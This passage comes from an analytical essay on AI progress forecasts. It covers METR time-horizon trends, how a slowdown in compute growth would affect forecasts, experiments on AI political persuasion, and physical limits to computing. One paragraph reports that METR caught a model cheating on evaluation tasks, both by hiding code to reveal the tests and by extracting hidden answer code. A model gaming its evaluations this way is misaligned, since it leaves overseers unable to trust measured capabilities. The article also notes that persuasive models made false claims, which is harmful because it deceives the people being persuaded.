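The record so far doesn't settle the matter. In August 2025 a reader in tdo's discussion thread pointed out that *AI 2027*'s accelerating line showed an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of that year, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes. This looked like strong evidence against the line, but Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives an 80% horizon of four hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, only a few months late. By Naam's account, however, the line had accelerated to tasks of several months by November 2026, when METR's newest 50% horizon was about a week.

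The doubling times also offer little support for continued acceleration in 2026. The estimate was 89 days in January and about 110 days in November. These estimates come from different sets of tasks, so they don't prove a slowdown, but the doubling time should have become shorter if the curve were heading to infinity.

Better evidence for acceleration comes from METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. Even if the figure is right, a single doubling of speed could be the start of a feedback loop or a one-time gain.

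In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi disagrees with the AI Futures Project and puts the chance that developers will build in 2027 a superintelligent system able to fully automate AI research at somewhat below 50%. He adds that small changes in the rate of acceleration can shift the date a lot.

### What an infinite horizon would mean

An agent's 50% horizon is the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%, and some agents' success rates may never fall that far. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of failing on the first day of a task, 10% on the second day, 5% on the third, and half as much on each day after that. It completes 80% of one-day tasks, 72% of two-day tasks and at least 65% of tasks of any greater length. Its 50% horizon is therefore infinite, although its 80% horizon is one day. If the risk stayed at 20% a day, the 50% horizon would be about three days.

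An infinite 50% horizon would therefore mean that the agent recovers from its mistakes well enough that making a task longer barely lowers its chance of success. The agent could still fail a third of its long tasks, or fail at every kind of work not included in the test tasks.

An AI that matched human ability would not necessarily have an infinite time horizon. METR calculates a task's length by averaging only the times of people who succeed at it. If most experts fail at year-long projects, a system exactly as good as they are would have a 50% horizon of less than a year.

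If METR's fitted curve of success probability slopes downward at all, it approaches zero for long enough tasks, so the method gives a finite horizon even for an agent whose true horizon is infinite. In practice, METR would see very large estimates with very wide error intervals, and would struggle to tell an infinite horizon from a test with too few difficult tasks.

### Why a plateau is hard to see coming

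Suppose that the horizon H follows a logistic curve over calendar time, with a ceiling K. While H is small, it grows almost exactly like an exponential. If E is the value that this exponential has reached at a given date, then

H = E ÷ (1 + E/K),  and so  1 − H/E = H/K

The shortfall from the exponential therefore equals the fraction of the ceiling that the horizon has reached. The table again uses a ceiling of 1,000 hours and an early doubling time of four months.

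| Actual horizon | Matching exponential | Shortfall | Months after the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 111 hours | 10% | 0 |
| 250 | 333 | 25% | 6 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 50% | 13 |
| 750 | 3,000 | 75% | 19 |
| 900 | 9,000 | 90% | 25 |

When the horizon is a tenth of its ceiling, METR would have to detect a shortfall of 10%, but its measurements are much less precise. According to Lee, the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, which is a factor of 2.4 below the estimate and 5.5 above it. Even if the error were only a factor of two in each direction, METR could not detect the bend from one model until the horizon reached half its ceiling, when only one more doubling would be possible.

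The same relation explains why estimates of a ceiling are so unstable. A 16-hour horizon that is 10% below the exponential implies a ceiling of 160 hours. The ceiling would be 320 hours if the horizon were 5% below, and 1,600 hours if it were 1% below.

A series of models can reveal a bend sooner than a single model can. If four models came out at about the same time with independent errors of a factor of two, their average would have an error of a factor of 1.4, small enough to detect the bend at 29% of the ceiling. With sixteen models, the bend would be detectable at 16%. The growth rate also falls by the same fraction as the shortfall, so at a quarter of the ceiling the doubling time has risen from 4 months to 5.3.

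In practice the gain is smaller, because METR tests all models on the same tasks, so the errors in their estimates are related. An error that affects every model equally does not distort the trend. But there are fewest of the longest tasks, and these matter most for the newest models, where a bend would first appear. Fitting the exponential to recent data also risks including part of the bend.

### How slower growth in compute would delay milestones

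Forecasters don't have to rely on the shape of the curve if they know what drives it. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, from November 2025, makes the horizon Y depend on training compute C multiplied by A, the gain from better algorithms:

Y = F(A × C)

The gain from algorithms in turn depends on compute. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which use an amount of compute E:

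dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is how fast A improves. The constant λ measures how much additional experiments help, and β measures how quickly further ideas become harder to find. If experimental compute grows at a constant rate, algorithmic progress settles within months at λ/β times that rate.

The paper assumes that training and experiments each take a constant share of total compute. Between 2019 and 2025, compute and the time horizon both grew at constant rates. In this model, that is possible only if each doubling of effective compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor. The horizon's growth rate is then proportional to that of total compute, so if compute's growth rate halves, the horizon's does too.

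The estimated exponent for training compute is 0.454, so ten times the training compute with the same algorithms raises the horizon 2.8-fold. With the paper's value of 0.95 for λ/β for OpenAI, ten times the total compute would raise the horizon almost eightfold, because the additional experiments would also produce better algorithms.

The paper bases its forecast on OpenAI's projection of its spending on compute, which The Information reported in 2025. In that projection, compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. The paper keeps the final growth rate constant after 2030 and assumes that compute per dollar continues to improve as it has in the past.

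| Milestone | Effect of the slowdown |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks at 50% success | 2 years later |
| One-month tasks at 50% success | 2033 instead of 2029 |
| One-month tasks at 80% success | 7 years later |

A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the growth needed to reach them happens after it begins. Suppose the horizon doubles every six months for two years and every twelve months after that. A milestone four doublings away still takes two years to reach, but one six doublings away takes four years instead of three, and one ten doublings away takes eight years instead of five.

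The paper tests one part of the theory on two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share training methods. If the theory is right, the horizon should follow a straight line against compute on logarithmic axes, with the same slope in both families. Lines with a shared slope explained 91% of the variation in 30 data points, and 95% after an adjustment for models trained on an inefficient mix of size and data. But only the Llama horizons came from METR's tasks, which the team ran less carefully than usual. The paper estimated the Qwen horizons from other benchmarks.

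The points for two families of models also level off slightly at the top. When the paper allowed for this, the delay for one-week tasks rose from two years to seven, so this slight leveling off changes the forecast more than the compute slowdown did in the main version.

A more basic weakness is that the paper assumes research needs only compute. This rules out the possibility that AI systems do the research and speed up progress without more chips. The paper also tests a version that includes human researchers, in which halving compute growth while staff numbers keep rising reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. That version still leaves out AI researchers, which METR considered the main cause of the speed-up at Anthropic.

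The assumption of proportional growth also rests on only two smooth trends. Anything else that grew exponentially between 2019 and 2025 would have shown the same constant ratio to the time horizon, so the ratio is not evidence that compute caused the time horizon to grow. The causal claim comes from the model, and the paper acknowledges that its test cannot distinguish this model from others with the same constant response.

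Later results are evidence against a constant ratio between compute growth and horizon growth. The paper found that OpenAI's compute and time horizons had grown at almost the same rate. If horizons now grow about tenfold a year, a constant ratio implies that compute should too, but Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew only about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. Either something besides compute has sped up progress, or METR's newer values aren't comparable with the old ones.

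The forecast's dates also now look too late. Starting from tasks that take a work week in September 2026, a doubling time of 3.6 months leads to one-month tasks in the spring of 2027, well before 2029, when the paper expected them without any slowdown. Its explanation of why hard milestones are delayed the most still holds to the extent that compute drives progress.

### When the tasks run out first

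Measurements can be flat or erratic because of the test as easily as because of the systems. To find the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it solves. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), most of the tasks that determined the original horizons took people eight hours or less, and by February even the larger set was nearly too easy for the best models. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

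Timing three people on each of 20 tasks that take 160 hours would require 9,600 hours of skilled work, almost five years of full-time work for one person. The measure has no maximum in principle, but the cost of this labor rises with task length and can limit what an evaluator can measure directly.

Cheating also makes a model's time horizon harder to measure. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would face. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR found that the measured horizon depended heavily on how it detected and scored cheating attempts.

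The same model behaviour can produce different time horizons depending on how the evaluator scores cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten 16-hour tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. If cheating counts as success, the score is 70% and the horizon appears longer than 16 hours. If cheating counts as failure, the score is 30% and the horizon appears shorter. If the evaluator leaves out the four tasks where the model cheated, the score is 50%.

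METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities kept growing exponentially. But when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The earlier levelling-off in what METR could measure was therefore at least partly due to the limits of its tasks, while the weakness in judgement seems to be in the models themselves.

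### Test tasks and real research

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's tasks are too unlike real work to tell us much. A program scores them, they involve no other people or agents, and few penalise mistakes or waste. He also criticises the estimates of how long humans take, which come from a small and biased sample. METR accepts much of the first objection and found that agents do worse on messier tasks. The unrealistic tasks make absolute time horizons less meaningful, but the trend can still be informative if the tasks are equally unrealistic for every model.

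Data from inside AI companies provides a partial check on METR's trend. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight. Naam estimates from OpenAI's data that the agents reach 80% success only on tasks that take people about 16 minutes, and that this horizon has grown far more slowly than METR's trend implies.

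A rough calculation suggests that the result depends on the success rate. If a logistic curve passes through OpenAI's two figures for each month, with each range of task lengths placed at its geometric midpoint, the horizons are:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled in about five months, not much slower than METR's trend, while the 80% horizon barely changed. Two data points per month are weak evidence, and the 80% values are extrapolated beyond the range of the data, although the October value matches Naam's. If the pattern is real, OpenAI's agents got better at completing hard tasks but not much more reliable on easy ones.

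The 50% horizon of about two hours is also far below the work week measured for GPT-6 Astra on METR's tasks. Some of that 18-fold gap may arise because METR bases task lengths on the times of contractors who are new to each task. Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the particular field can be up to ten times as fast.

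## Persuasion: when the audience sets the limit

Unlike a time horizon, the share of people an AI system persuades has a maximum, and how close the system gets to it depends on the people as well as the system. Since 2024, experiments on political persuasion have tested how much more persuasive AI systems become as they grow more capable.

### Measures with and without a maximum

Unlike revenue, test scores also have a maximum. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that this difference can determine whether extra compute seems to matter. The paper compares a leading developer that spends more on compute every year with one whose budget stays constant. Better chips and algorithms make effective compute grow exponentially for both, but it grows faster for the leader.

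A measure is called *meek* if the leader's advantage eventually shrinks to zero and *mighty* if it doesn't. Every measure with a maximum is meek, because both developers approach the same level. A measure without a maximum is meek only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. In base 10, this double logarithm rises only from 1 to 2 as compute goes from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰.

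The gap between two systems can look different depending on the measure. In this invented example, the leader's 50% time horizon quadruples each year and the follower's doubles. Success on four-hour tasks follows a logistic curve.

| Year | Leader's horizon | Follower's horizon | Leader's success on four-hour tasks | Follower's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 16 hours | 4 hours | 80% | 50% |
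| 4 | 256 hours | 16 hours | 98% | 80% |
| 6 | 4,096 hours | 64 hours | 99.9% | 94% |

The leader's advantage peaks at around 30 points and then falls to 6 when measured by success rate, but it never stops growing when measured by task length. Someone who needs only four-hour tasks will eventually have little reason to pay for the leading system, while someone with ever longer projects will always prefer it. The gap in success rate can still last for years, so its eventual narrowing is little help in predicting who will be ahead in the near future.

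Chess has the same two kinds of measure, strength and win rate. Suppose there are no draws and a program wins 99% of its games against a human champion, so that its odds of winning make it 99 times as strong. A program ten times as strong as that would win 99.9%. The win rate rises by less than one percentage point because the champion was already losing almost every game.

### Single messages and model size

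Researchers usually measure persuasion by asking people to rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 and comparing the average with a control group's. An effect of six percentage points could mean that everyone moved by six points or that a few people moved a long way. If the average starts at 50, it can rise by up to 50 points, far more than in any of these experiments, so the scale's maximum can't explain why the effects stopped growing.

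*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether larger models write more persuasive messages. The researchers had 24 models write 720 messages of about 200 words on ten US policy issues. The experiment ran in April and May 2024 with 25,982 American adults. Most read one AI-written message, some read one written by a human, and the control group read none.

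A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 2.9 points. The two leading models of the time, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, were not significantly more persuasive than one with 7 billion parameters.

A constant gain from each tenfold increase in model size means diminishing returns, but it doesn't imply a ceiling. The team inferred a ceiling in a later, exploratory analysis, when they tried other curves and one that levels off fit best. Under that curve, a model with 30 trillion parameters would be only 1.25 points more persuasive than one with 300 billion, whereas the original slope would add 5.8 points. The evidence for the levelling curve was modest. When the team predicted each model's result from the others, the average error was 1.40 for the levelling curve and 1.47 for the original one.

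A second finding made a ceiling more plausible. The team scored messages on whether they were legible, stayed on topic and argued the intended side of the issue. Larger models scored higher, and once the team adjusted for this score, model size no longer predicted persuasion. The leading models already had perfect scores. Part of the apparent gain in persuasiveness from size may have come from models becoming able to write a coherent argument.

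The team's preprint, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), had reported an "imminent ceiling" for such messages. The published version put the ceiling at about 12 points, but limited the claim to single messages from models not trained to persuade and said that such training could raise the ceiling.

### Conversations, training and prompts

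The next study removed both restrictions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. The team varied the model's size, instructions and *post-training* (the training that follows pretraining).

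| Change | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute | 1.6 |
| Conversation instead of one 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of similar size | 3.5 |
| Second model picks the most persuasive of 12 or more replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 |
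| Training on earlier successful conversations | 0.3 (not significant) |

Matching the gain between the two versions of GPT-4o through scale alone would take about 160 times the compute, according to the study's fit. Scale had no reliable effect among models that commercial developers had trained in their own ways, though the uncertainty was wide. Using a second model to select replies raised a small, 8-billion-parameter model from about 6 points to 9, level with the older GPT-4o. The University of Oxford (2025) emphasised this result when *Science* published the study.

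The methods mostly worked by adding more information to the conversation. Conditions with more checkable claims had larger effects, and the models made more false claims in several of the most persuasive conditions. The team estimated that the best combination of everything it had tried would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

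These experiments did not show whether AI could beat people who are good at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In three of the experiments, participants discussed one of ten British policy proposals without being told whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

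| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a tournament of 1,154 workers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved by about one point, which was too little to distinguish from chance.

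The AI lost its lead when the team held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Under the limits, it did as well as the coached debaters, give or take about 1.7 points, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. The team changed length and speed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects, but it suggests that the debaters were limited by how fast they could research and type, not by the quality of their arguments.

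In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence. The difference in real behaviour is large, but giving away part of a £1 bonus is much easier than changing a vote or agreeing to a monthly payment.

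### Audience, format or method

The flattening in the single-message study could have come from the audience, if people's opinions can move only so far in one sitting. It could also have come from the format, if 200 words are too few for a better writer to do better, or from the method, because nobody had trained or carefully instructed the models to persuade.

The later results are evidence against the idea that the audience caused that first plateau. GPT-4.5 moved people by about 7 points with a single message and by 10.5 in conversation. The model and the population were the same in both cases, so people could evidently be moved further than the single message had moved them.

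They support the format explanation more strongly, though researchers don't all agree. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages on controversial American issues were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. That result doesn't rule out a moderate benefit, which the British study found with two different models. The amount of information may matter more than the exchange itself, since the AI lost much of its advantage in conversation when it had to keep its replies short.

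Some methods also made models more persuasive. The gap in persuasiveness between two versions of one model was larger than a hundredfold increase in compute would predict, and a simple instruction to use evidence helped a good deal. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people had feared most, added little. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had already found no significant benefit from tailoring single messages.

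There could still be an audience limit at a higher level. The 2025 study estimated an effect of 15.9 points for its best combination. In the 2026 contests, newer models given the most effective known instructions scored 13 to 14. The comparison is loose because the issues and control groups differed, but it shows no sign that persuasion rose as steeply as other abilities did over that year.

People's reading speed could limit how much an AI can persuade them in a conversation. Across the conditions of the 2026 study, persuasion rose with the logarithm of the number of claims. Tripling the claims from 12 to 37 went with a gain of 4.2 points, so another 4.2 points would take about 114 claims. At the AI's usual number of words per claim, that is nearly 6,000 words. To get through them in a 14-minute conversation, people would have to read more than 400 words a minute, faster than most can, and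 still find time to reply. An AI could be more persuasive within that limit by making its claims shorter or choosing them better.

### Attention, reach and fading

Outside an experiment, a persuader first has to get someone's attention. The conversations in the 2026 study lasted a median of 14 minutes, and participants were paid. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that these conditions are hard to reproduce elsewhere, and that exposure to online content varies far more than its persuasiveness does.

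A campaign's total effect is roughly the share of people it reaches multiplied by the effect on each. Suppose 1% of voters agree to a conversation that moves them by 13 points, while 30% read a message that moves them by 6. The conversations shift average opinion by 0.13 points and the messages by 1.8. Doubling the AI's persuasiveness in conversation would raise the 0.13 only to 0.26. Checks on who may open an account or send messages can limit reach further.

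However, hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, so a company that runs one doesn't have to find an audience. It would only need users to bring up politics, or to keep listening when the chatbot brought it up.

Distrust might also protect people, but the evidence for this is weak so far. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. But that research tested people who were already reading a message, and distrust could also stop people from starting a conversation. The human persuaders in these experiments were strangers, and a friend or family doctor might be more persuasive than either a debater or an AI.

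Counter-messages remain largely untested, because participants heard only one side in each conversation. If opposing effects subtract, an AI that moves people by 13 points has a net effect of 5 points against a debater who moves them back by 8, and none against an equally persuasive AI. But the effects may not subtract, because whoever speaks first may have an advantage, or people may stop listening to both sides.

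The evidence on how persuasion fades is better. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, 2,782 participants from the contests with debaters answered a follow-up survey, most of them about ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. The increase in donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months.

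Because the effect of persuasion fades, it can level off even if the persuader never stops. Suppose each monthly conversation adds 10 points and 40% of the total effect survives until the next. The total is 10 points after the first conversation, 14 after the second and 15.6 after the third, and it never passes 17. A more persuasive AI or more frequent conversations would raise that limit. But nobody has tested the assumption that a fifth conversation on the same subject works as well as the first.

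### When the task is done

Once a system can do a task, extra ability at that task is worth little. A cheap smartphone can already beat the world chess champion, so a better chess program wouldn't change that result. The last improvements can also be expensive. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times the training compute under a standard scaling law. Going from 99% to 99.5% accuracy might justify that expense in surgery, but hardly in drafting emails. Very large hydrogen bombs similarly had little extra use, because smaller ones could destroy most targets.

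The usual reply is that more capable systems take on new tasks. There may be no limit to the number of tasks, even though performance on each one has a maximum. AI persuasion has already gone from writing messages to holding conversations and raising money. A fraudster who can reliably deceive one person gains little from a more convincing AI, but a lot from one that can find and contact a thousand more people.

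Whether the reply works depends on what the new tasks are worth. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute lets a system complete one more task. If every task is worth $10 billion a year, the total grows by $10 billion with each one and has no maximum. If each is worth half as much as the one before, the total goes from $10 billion to $15 billion to $17.5 billion and never reaches $20 billion. Even in the first case, each new task costs the developer ten times as much as the last, so the developer will eventually stop adding compute unless it gets cheaper or the new tasks are worth more than the old ones.

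Competition can keep extra ability valuable after a task is nearly done. An election campaign only needs an AI more persuasive than its opponent's. In a close race, a one-point advantage could matter a great deal even if both systems are near the limit of what voters will accept. Fogelson and colleagues note that such contests don't fit their division into meek and mighty measures, because the reward depends on rank. Two campaigns could both keep paying for better systems while their efforts largely cancelled out.

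## How far AI could go if only physics limited it

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a short note from the research organisation Forethought, estimates how much AI could still improve if budgets, laws and public opposition did not matter. It measures this improvement in orders of magnitude (OOMs, or factors of ten) of effective compute, which combines hardware and software progress.

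| Source of growth | Room left |
|---|---|
| Better software | 12 OOMs |
| Better chips | 6 OOMs |
| More chips, powered by energy captured on Earth | 5 OOMs |
| Still more chips, powered by all the energy the Sun emits | a further 9 OOMs |

The total is 23 OOMs with energy captured on Earth and 32 with all of the Sun's energy. By comparison, training compute grew by about 4 OOMs between GPT-2 and GPT-4. Forethought calls the note rough and says it is less confident than usual in its methods. The four estimates differ a lot in quality. The one for chips starts from a law of physics, while the one for software is mostly judgement.

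### The energy needed to erase a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least a certain amount of heat:

E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. A bit that might be 0 or 1 before erasure is always 0 afterwards, so erasing it halves the number of possible states of the memory. Under the second law of thermodynamics, total disorder can't fall, so the surroundings must become more disordered by absorbing heat. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, so one joule can erase at most about 3 × 10²⁰ bits.

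Ordinary chips erase bits all the time. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) gives the example of an AND gate that outputs 0. Its inputs could have been 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 0, and the output doesn't show which.

Forethought uses this to estimate a limit for chips. An operation that turns two 8-bit numbers into one loses 8 bits, and intermediate steps lose a few more, so the note assumes 10 erasures per FLOP:

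3 × 10²⁰ ÷ 10 = 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule

Today's chips reach about 10¹³ FLOP per joule. The limit is 3 million times as high, a gap of 6.5 orders of magnitude, which is rounded down to 6 in the totals.

Ten erasures at the minimum energy is close to a best case. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, expect that storing a bit reliably takes 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum. That alone would reduce the gap to between 4.5 and 5.5 orders of magnitude. Cooling the chip would lower the minimum, but on Earth the refrigerator would use at least as much energy as the chip saved.

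### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies only to erasure, so a computer that never discards information could in principle use less energy. Suppose a gate takes two bits, A and B, and outputs A and a second bit, which is 1 if A and B differ and 0 if they match. Anyone who has both outputs can work out B, so the gate erases nothing. Engineers call a computer built from such gates *reversible*.

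The gates also need circuits that recover the energy stored in them instead of losing it as heat. These circuits generally have to switch slowly, and the computer has to keep its intermediate results until it can run the calculation backwards to clear them. Ho and colleagues leave reversible designs out of their estimate because they would require substantially different chips. Forethought notes that reversible designs could raise the limit but also leaves them out of its 6.5 OOMs, so that figure is a bound in principle only for ordinary computing.

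### What present chip technology could reach

Ho and colleagues also estimated a much nearer limit, for chips of the kind that manufacturers make now. They added the energy needed to switch transistors to the energy needed to charge the wires between them:

energy per FLOP = Q × N + c × L × N × V²

Q is the energy per switch, N is the number of transistors that switch (with one wire charged for each), c is the capacitance per metre of wire, L is the average wire length and V is the voltage. The estimate comes from sampling many times from a plausible range for each quantity. The central result, converted to 16-bit arithmetic, was 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per joule. Nvidia's H100 reaches 1.4 × 10¹², so present technology could improve about 207-fold, or 2.3 OOMs. There is roughly a two-in-three chance that the true figure is between 40-fold and 1,000-fold.

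At this limit, a 4-bit operation would still use as much energy as about 74,000 erasures at Landauer's minimum. Even a very simple multiplier switches dozens of transistors, and its wires need enough voltage to work. In theory, a transistor can still switch at 0.036 volts, compared with about 0.7 volts today. But at that voltage, it carries at most four times as much current when it's on as it leaks when it's off, so a complex circuit would make too many errors. The same kind of leakage helped end the growth of clock speeds.

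At the recent pace of one doubling every 2.7 years, a 207-fold improvement would take about 21 years, and the full 6.5 orders of magnitude would take about 58.

A limit on efficiency would also limit how cheap computing could get. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 in 2023 at $30,000 and the electricity to run it for five years at about $3,000. If manufacturers gave the chips away but efficiency stayed the same, computing would be only 11 times cheaper. With a 207-fold gain in efficiency as well, it would be about 2,300 times cheaper. Beyond that, the price could fall only if electricity got cheaper or the technology changed.

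### Energy from the Earth and the Sun

Forethought estimates that data centres use 1 to 1.5% of the world's electricity and that AI accounts for 10 to 20% of that, so AI chips use 0.1 to 0.3% of the total. If their share grew 100-fold and solar power on Earth raised the economy's energy supply 3,000-fold, AI would have 300,000 times as much power as today, or about 5.5 orders of magnitude more, rounded down to 5. Collecting all the energy the Sun emits would multiply that by another billion.

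The world now uses roughly 19 trillion watts of power. Three thousand times that is about a third of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Collecting that much is physically possible, but it would leave little room for farms, forests or a normal climate. It is reasonable to set human constraints aside in this kind of calculation, as long as nobody reads the result as a forecast.

### The software estimate

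For software, Forethought assumes that a human lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴ FLOP and that training a future GPT-6 would take 10²⁹. If the model is about as capable as a person, its training is five orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning.

The note then adds 4 to 10 OOMs because the human brain is probably not the best possible learner. People spend little of their lives on focused study, they have to communicate through speech and text, and evolution searches blindly for better designs. This brings the total to 9 to 15 OOMs, with a midpoint of 12.

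The range of 4 to 10 OOMs comes from a separate paper by Davidson and Houlden, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. In the paper's online discussion, Davidson explained that he had asked various people how much each kind of improvement might add. The low guesses added up to 4 OOMs and the high ones to 12, which Davidson and Houlden cut to 10 in case they had counted some gains twice. The guesses ran from 3-fold to 300-fold for better data, and from 3-fold to 30-fold for fundamental improvements to the brain's learning algorithm.

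A reader asked why the last range didn't go up to 300-fold or 3 million-fold, since known physical limits hardly constrain it. Davidson conceded that this part was "especially ungrounded" and that the range should be much wider. He still thought the estimate contained some evidence, because the interviews could have turned up no large improvements, but they turned up several. That is fair, but the interviews support the claim that there is room for improvement beyond the brain much better than they support any particular number.

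The result also depends on the comparison model. OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 in September 2026, probably trained with far less compute than the note assumed. If its training compute followed the trend from Grok 3, it used about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The table changes one input at a time, except in the last row.

| Changed assumption | Software | Total with energy from Earth | Total with the whole Sun |
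|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 OOMs | 23 OOMs | 32 OOMs |
| Brains could be improved by 10 OOMs | 15 | 26 | 35 |
| Brains could be improved by only 4 OOMs | 9 | 20 | 29 |
| Brains could not be improved at all | 5 | 16 | 25 |
| Human learning takes 10²⁶ FLOP | 10 | 21 | 30 |
| GPT-6 took 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 10.6 | 21.6 | 30.6 |
| Only 4 OOMs above the brain, and both previous changes | 5.6 | 16.6 | 25.6 |

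Even the pessimistic rows leave a lot of room for improvement, mainly because 11 of the orders of magnitude come from chips and energy. But the software figure can fall by more than half, and that figure matters most for whether AI could improve quickly by rewriting its own algorithms, without waiting for new chips or power plants.

### The human brain as an existence proof

Humans show that general intelligence doesn't require as much power or data as present AI systems use. A person runs on about 100 watts, according to *But won't we run out of data*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book that warns against building superintelligent AI. The page concludes that a shortage of data or electricity would delay developers only until they found more efficient methods.

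Training a large AI model takes far more energy and data than a person uses in 30 years. A person's body uses about 26 megawatt-hours in that time. Training Grok 3 used around 430,000 megawatt-hours, about 16,000 times as much, if its site drew 150 MW for 120 days. A person who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 330 million words over 30 years, while Meta trained Llama 3 on about 12 trillion.

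Very little of the power difference seems to come from the chips. If a person does 10²⁴ FLOP of learning in 30 years on 100 watts, that is about 10¹³ FLOP per joule, the same as Forethought's figure for today's hardware. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's power, so counting only the brain makes a person five times as efficient. On these numbers, people take so much less energy to train mostly because they need far fewer operations, so the brain is mainly evidence that much better learning methods exist.

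The brain is good evidence that power and data don't limit AI in principle at the human level, but it is weak evidence about when developers will find those methods. The Sun shows that steady nuclear fusion is possible, yet nobody has built a commercial fusion power station. Comparing AI with the brain also leaves out everything people learn through sight and touch, and the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that shaped the brain before any individual started learning. Developers may need extra compute to make up for some of that.

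### Carlini's case for wide error bars

Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, draws a more cautious conclusion from the lack of known limits. In March 2025, a week before he joined Anthropic, he wrote that he would not be surprised if language models surpassed human experts at most economically useful mental work within three to five years, or if they only got somewhat better and cheaper.

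Carlini argues that no known law limits language models in the way that physical laws stop a tower from reaching the Moon. Critics often make this comparison because each new floor brings the tower closer, but it can never arrive. Instead of citing such a law, people have predicted that models would never do particular things, and models have then done many of them. Carlini made this mistake himself when he was fairly sure that a system trained to predict the next word could not stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs. He asks sceptics to write down in advance which achievement would change their minds.

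Carlini is less sure who has the burden of proof. Someone who promises a machine that can do everything should normally have to show that it's possible. But once a trend has held over six orders of magnitude, perhaps anyone who expects it to fail within the next three should explain why. Carlini believes that something will stop exponential growth, but says he doesn't know what.

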